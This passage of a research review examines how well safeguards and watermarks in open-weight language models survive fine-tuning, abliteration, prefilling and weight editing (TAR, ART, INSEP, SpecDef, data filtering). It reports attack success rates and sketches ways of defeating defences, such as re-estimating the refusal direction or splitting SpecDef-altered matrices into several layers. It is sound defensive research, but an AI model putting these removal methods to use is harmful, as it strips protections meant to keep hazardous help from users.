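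The counting method also affects the size of the increase. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it. When they chose a single version in advance, the attack succeeded against TAR on 6% of requests from BeaverTails, 30% from AdvBench and 40% from HarmBench, but it still succeeded against SEAM on 58% from BeaverTails. The edit is therefore a serious weakness for SEAM under either count, while the damage to TAR depends heavily on how many versions the attacker tries.

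*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, supports the same conclusion. It tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small model trained for safety from the start, and a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Harmful response rates rose substantially under two kinds of attack that need no training: a malicious system prompt combined with prefilling, and suppression of the model's internal refusal signal. None of the three models is described as having been trained against simulated fine-tuning, so the study is better evidence of how widespread the weakness is than of whether protection from that training carries over.

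Protection against hostile inputs does not carry over well to fine-tuning either. In the TAR paper's tests, R2D2, a defence that uses classical adversarial training against hostile prompts, allowed 25.0% of attacks to succeed before fine-tuning and 78.3% afterwards. Representation rerouting, which redirects the model's activations on harmful requests, allowed only 1.4% of attacks to succeed when they used prompts alone. After fine-tuning, the rate was 84.8%, worse than the 72.5% for the same Llama model without the defence. *TamperBench* found almost no worst-case benefit from CRL, which is designed to resist attacks through a model's inputs and embeddings.

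### Adding the edit to training

Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to training, calling the method abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART simulates abliteration on the current model and trains the original weights so that the edited model predicts harmful answers badly. A second loss term preserves the unedited model's refusals. Like TAR, ART uses a first-order gradient.

According to the ART paper's abstract, the method reduces attack success by 10% to 20%, but individual results vary more widely. On Gemma3-1B, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Attacks that combined abliteration with prefilling still succeeded between 56% and 68% of the time.

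ART also helped against prefilling, which it does not simulate. Used alone, it lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 5%. Some of this drop may come from a general increase in refusals, because the model's refusals of harmless requests also rose from none to 11%. Adding ART to TAR, though, lowered refusals of harmless requests from 13.5% to 5.0%, so ART does not always make a model more cautious.

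The most useful experiment applied both fine-tuning and abliteration to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is the success rate for an attacker who chooses the better of the two attacks:

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
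| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, possibly in part because of its objective. TAR's developers had already found that a model trained to predict harmful text badly can recover quickly when an attacker fine-tunes it. TAR's protection carried over slightly to abliteration, lowering the attack's success rate by 16 percentage points.

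Combining TAR and ART protected the model about as well as ART alone against abliteration and somewhat better than TAR alone against fine-tuning. But Kuo and colleagues applied ART after TAR instead of drawing both changes at random in one training run, and they did not test a TAR model given the same amount of extra training without the simulated edit. The extra training itself could therefore account for some of the difference.

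### Does adding more changes close the gaps?

These results could mean that protection extends to more kinds of change as developers train against more of them. The TAR patch helped against most of the other attacks, and adding ART to TAR reduced the success rate of the attacker's better option from 83% to 67%. A developer with enough computing power could continue by adding LoRA, then whatever attack still succeeds.

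A less hopeful reading is that each addition protects only against changes similar to the simulated one, so an attacker can try something else. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *INSEP* that this problem arises even within abliteration, which relies on an estimate of the refusal signal. Training against one estimate makes the defence depend on it, they argue, and an attacker can make another from different data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) gives the example of DDO, a defence that plants a decoy for abliteration to remove, leaving refusal intact. An attacker who makes a new estimate restores the attack's success rate to 65%.

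Brugere and colleagues target what the attacks have in common instead of adding more simulated edits. Their method, INSEP, trains the model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction the edit relies on, while preserving its refusals and ordinary answers. It had the best average score among seven defences, including ART and Booster, across eight models. This suggests that a developer who knows what a group of attacks has in common can protect against several of them at once. Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, so their results do not show that the protection extends to other groups of attacks.

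So far, protection has carried over to longer or rearranged versions of the same attack and to changes that damage the weights in similar ways, but mostly not to changes that work differently. This limit matters less for a watermark, because quantization and pruning usually do it little harm and a developer could concentrate on merging and fine-tuning. It matters more for a safeguard, because an attacker may need only one kind of change that the safeguard isn't protected against.

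There is still very little evidence on training against several kinds of change together. TAR's six simulated attacks are all variants of full fine-tuning. Combining TAR and ART covers two kinds, but Kuo and colleagues tested the combination mainly on the changes it had trained for. Neither Scharff and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues trained one watermark against both merging and fine-tuning.

A fair experiment would train four versions of the same model: one to withstand merging, one to withstand fine-tuning, one to withstand both, and one with no such training. All four would get the same data and number of updates, and the first three would get the same total amount of simulated modification. The researchers would then test each version against merging, fine-tuning and a third damaging change that none had been trained to withstand. If the version trained against both did best on the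 third change, that would be evidence that training against a variety of changes gives general protection. If it did well only on merging and fine-tuning, developers would have to keep adding changes to the training one at a time.

The versions should also be equally strong before any modification. For a watermark, this means matching the detector's average score and the text quality. For a safeguard, it means matching refusals and general ability, so that a damaged model is not mistaken for a safe one. The attacks need equal budgets, but researchers should tune them separately for each version, since an attack designed for one defence may fail against another for trivial reasons.

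Brugere and colleagues set a good example for much of this. They retrained every defence on the same eight models and used the same attacks, judge and questions throughout. They also trained each defence with three random seeds and ran each attack with three, which separates luck in training from luck in the attack. The four-way comparison would take the least computing for watermarks, because merge training needs so little.

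## Do other ways of building in a property make it last longer?

A property can also last without adversarial training against later modifications. The most durable protection against hazardous knowledge so far comes from leaving the relevant text out of training. One fingerprint survived every fine-tuning run in its developers' tests because its owner can combine a weak signal from many answers. However, researchers seldom test such methods and modification-adversarial training on the same model with the same modification, so fair comparisons are rare.

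### Spreading a fingerprint over a whole topic

Most fingerprints depend on the model repeating a few memorised answers. The semantically conditioned fingerprint from Gloaguen and colleagues covers a whole subject instead, which in their main experiments is anything written in French. They use watermark distillation to teach the model a red-green watermark for French text. On all other text, they penalise any token whose probability rises above what the original model gave it:

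L = (distillation loss on French text) + λ Σ max(p_new − p_original, 0)

Probabilities add up to 1, so if none of them rises, none can fall. The second term is therefore zero only when the model behaves exactly as before outside French.

To check a suspect service, the owner sends 1,000 French prompts, joins the replies (each up to 200 tokens) and counts the green tokens across all of them. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the watermark until only 51% of tokens are green, compared with the 50% expected without a watermark. A single 200-token reply would then give z = 0.28, which is too low to be useful evidence, while 200,000 tokens would give z = 8.9.

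Gloaguen and colleagues tested three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Detection succeeded every time after LoRA and full fine-tuning on Alpaca and two other datasets, and after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. It also succeeded after fine-tuning on French conversations, although each reply then carried a weaker signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning on Alpaca cut the instructional fingerprint's success rate to 0.2 and the scalable fingerprint's to zero. The scalable fingerprint used 1,024 queries, so a larger number of queries doesn't explain the difference. But its developers found that at least 77% of its pairs still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, so this test may have been unusually severe. The main tests did not include merging.

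A success rate of 1.0 is a poor measure of how much of the watermark remains. The watermark may be far too faint to identify a single French essay, which a text watermark has to do. The fair comparison is with other fingerprints such as MergePrint, which also survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and 8-bit quantization, but nobody has tested the two side by side. The approaches may also be compatible, since a developer could distil the French watermark through simulated merges, as MAT does.

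### A watermark in the last layer

OpenStamp is meant to label individual texts. Bakshi and colleagues change only the unembedding matrix U, the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state h into a score for every token:

logits = (U + GSP) h

P rearranges the model's internal states so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. S uses the rearranged states to choose one of several green lists, and G raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Bakshi and colleagues fit P and S to the model's internal states, but they don't fine-tune the model or simulate any modification.

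On Llama-2-7B, the detector caught 99.8% of texts before quantization and all of them after 4-bit or 8-bit quantization. The methods differ more after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, OpenStamp detected 100% of news texts, Unremovable 97% and GaussMark 78%. On answers to instructions, OpenStamp and Unremovable both detected about 70%, and GaussMark 30%. OpenStamp stayed ahead of the others during 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text, though its detection rate also fell.

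Some of that lead may come from the detector, which measures how much more likely each token is under the watermarked model than under the original. This uses more information than counting green tokens. When Bakshi and colleagues applied this detector to an ordinary red-green watermark, detection of Wikipedia text at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from about 91% to over 99%. The developer must also keep the original last layer private, so the method can't protect a model that is already public.

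Their main tests don't include merging either, but the formula gives some idea of its effect. A linear merge with the original model produces U + αGSP, so an equal merge halves the bonus on green tokens and changes nothing else. This could still make the watermark harder to detect. GaussMark, which also adds a fixed change to the weights, lost more than half its detections in an equal merge. No one has fine-tuned OpenStamp, PRO and MAT under the same conditions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still lists fine-tuning and weight editing among the ways to deliberately remove a label from open weights.

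### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Safeguards added to a finished model have to suppress something it has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering related text out of the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the models' general abilities did not visibly decline.

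The attackers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text for about 10,000 steps, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models withstood this better than models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This fits the idea that a filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the subject to recover, so an attacker has to teach it.

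Good data for this could be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP exams and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make.

They did not test TAR, which they considered expensive and delicate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, put TAR and a filtered model through the same relearning test. They counted the steps each model needed to score above 60% on the WMDP biology exam:

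| Model | Score before attack | Steps at learning rate 0.00001 | Steps at learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | still at 48% after 510 | 126 |

The filtered model lasted longer than TAR at both rates, but 126 steps is far short of 10,000. The exam may explain part of that gap. The undefended Llama started below the 60% target, so some of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer the questions. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered model also differs from the Llama models in architecture and training history, and even the unfiltered version of it learned little at rates below 0.00001. The test therefore favours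 filtering over TAR but can't establish the size of the advantage.

Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but every defence failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with a supplied abstract. This failure matters less if the attacker could read the paper themselves, unless the model can also help them apply it.

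Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering out whole scientific fields can produce durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity, refusal or narrow scientific topics does not. They also cite an attempt on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, where filtering was ineffective. So filtering is an alternative to TAR's biology safeguard but not to its refusal safeguard, and only for a developer who can afford to retrain the model from scratch.

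### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Even if a property survives many attacks, another might remove it. A proof could rule that out, at least for a defined set of changes. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) gives such a proof for small image classifiers. To watermark a network, the owner trains it to give preset labels to a secret collection of trigger images. This is closer to what a language-model developer would call a fingerprint.

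During training, they add random Gaussian noise to all the weights, measure the error on the trigger images, average the gradient over 100 draws of noise, and update the original weights. This is modification-adversarial training with random noise as the simulated change. The ownership test uses noise too. The owner makes many noisy copies of the suspect network and takes the median of their accuracies on the trigger images. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then for every change δ to the weights that is shorter than ε,

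median accuracy at θ + δ ≥ p-quantile of accuracy at θ, where p = Φ(−ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, p is about 0.16. So if 84% of the noisy copies recognise at least half the trigger images before an attack, the median copy will still recognise at least half after any change of length less than 1. A shift that is small compared with the noise can't change the distribution of noisy copies much.

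On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method guaranteed 100% accuracy on one set of trigger images after weight changes of length up to 0.6, 51% at length 1 and 5% at 1.2. Realistic fine-tuning moves the weights further than this. One pass over the data moved them by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker's fine-tuning takes the weights outside the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass.

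More noise enlarges the region a little but lowers the network's ordinary accuracy. A deeper problem is that the length of a change doesn't determine how much it harms the network. A deliberately destructive change of length 1.8 reduced ordinary accuracy to 8%, which is worse than guessing, so a guarantee that reached much further would have to cover ruined networks. But fine-tuning can move the weights ten times as far and leave a useful network, because it moves them in less harmful directions.

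On the noisy test, the watermark often outlasted its guarantee, and it still scored 100% after 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. That score may overstate how well the watermark survived, because all the trigger images in this experiment had the same label, and a network that gave every image that label would also score 100%. The noisy test also requires the suspect network's weights. On the ordinary test, which an owner could run on a remote service, the watermark's accuracy after the same fine-tuning was 11%, compared with 14% for a watermark trained without noise.

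### A proof that depends on what the attacker knows

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, use a different method to get a guarantee. Their watermark, called Unremovable in the comparisons above, adds a random number to each token's last-layer bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. This number is a fixed, secret bonus or penalty for that token, and the detector adds up these numbers over the distinct tokens in a text.

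With n tokens in the vocabulary, the watermark is a vector of length about ε√n. Someone who knew the original biases could subtract it. Someone who did not would have to guess its direction, and in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions almost any guess is nearly at right angles to the right one. Christ and colleagues prove that such an attacker almost certainly can't remove the watermark and stay within a distance of

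εn / √(log n)

from the original biases. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 57 times the length of the watermark, and they treat a model so far from the original as low in quality.

The proof assumes that an attacker who has seen the released biases believes the original ones are normally distributed around the released values, with the same spread as the watermark. Real attackers know more, because prominent open models have no such biases and a user can delete the added ones. The proof can therefore be correct and still give these models no protection.

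Detecting the watermark from text requires further assumptions, including that the text is varied and that the attacker changes only the last-layer biases. Fine-tuning normally changes the rest of the model as well. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a successful attack on the other weights could be turned into an attack on the biases, but leave the proof to future work. Their experiments add noise to the biases and replace words in the text, but don't include fine-tuning. In the 2025 survey of open-model watermarks, this watermark went undetected in most texts after full fine-tuning on web text.

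The guarantee is also weak for short texts. At ε = 0.3, it guarantees nothing for texts with fewer than about 125 distinct tokens, and most texts in the experiments had fewer than 100.

### Making fine-tuning itself fail

Rosati and colleagues try to protect a safeguard by making the whole model hard to fine-tune. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), can be illustrated with a toy model that has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. If the developer multiplies a by 10,000 and divides b by 10,000, the output stays the same, but any change to b now has 10,000 times the effect. A learning rate that used to work now makes training diverge, and a rate low enough to be stable may be too low for the model to learn anything.

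In a real model, SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. SpecDef also adds a layer next to each matrix to cancel the effect of this change on the output. The theorem shows that large enough singular values force up the curvature of the loss, and standard bounds on the number of training steps grow with curvature. These bounds describe difficult cases, so they don't prove that every fine-tuning run will be slow.

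The experiments support the idea. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained to forget hazardous biology relearned it in about 26 to 120 steps. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke down almost at once. Benchmark scores before the attack changed by no more than about one point, even with much larger multipliers. But smaller multipliers can backfire. In one harmful fine-tuning test, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average time to break down or reach the target score from 293 steps to 33, and the average final score was above the target.

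Ordinary fine-tuning stays within the setting this theory describes, as long as the user leaves the altered layers alone. But SpecDef blocks harmless training along with harmful training, which removes one of the main reasons to release a model's weights. A developer could not use it for a watermark meant to survive while people adapt the model.

An attacker who understands the method can undo it, most simply by multiplying each altered matrix by its compensating layer, which restores the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prove that hiding the compensation would not fix it, because an attacker can always split an altered matrix into k layers, each of which stretches its inputs by only the k-th root of the original amount. If the multiplier is one billion, for example, each of four layers multiplies by only about 178. When the researchers tried this on a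 single altered layer, the model relearned the hazardous material in 30 steps.

Altering every layer makes the attack require more resources, but not enough to prevent it. On a 360-million-parameter model with a multiplier of 10 million, the attacker needed about ten times as many parameters, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Rosati and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions about the network, that any method of raising curvature without limit must act through the weight matrices, so it is open to the same attack. This is relevant to modification-adversarial training to the extent that a safeguard works by making fine-tuning slow or unstable, as outside evaluators suspect TAR partly does. It does not apply to a model that never learned the hazardous material.
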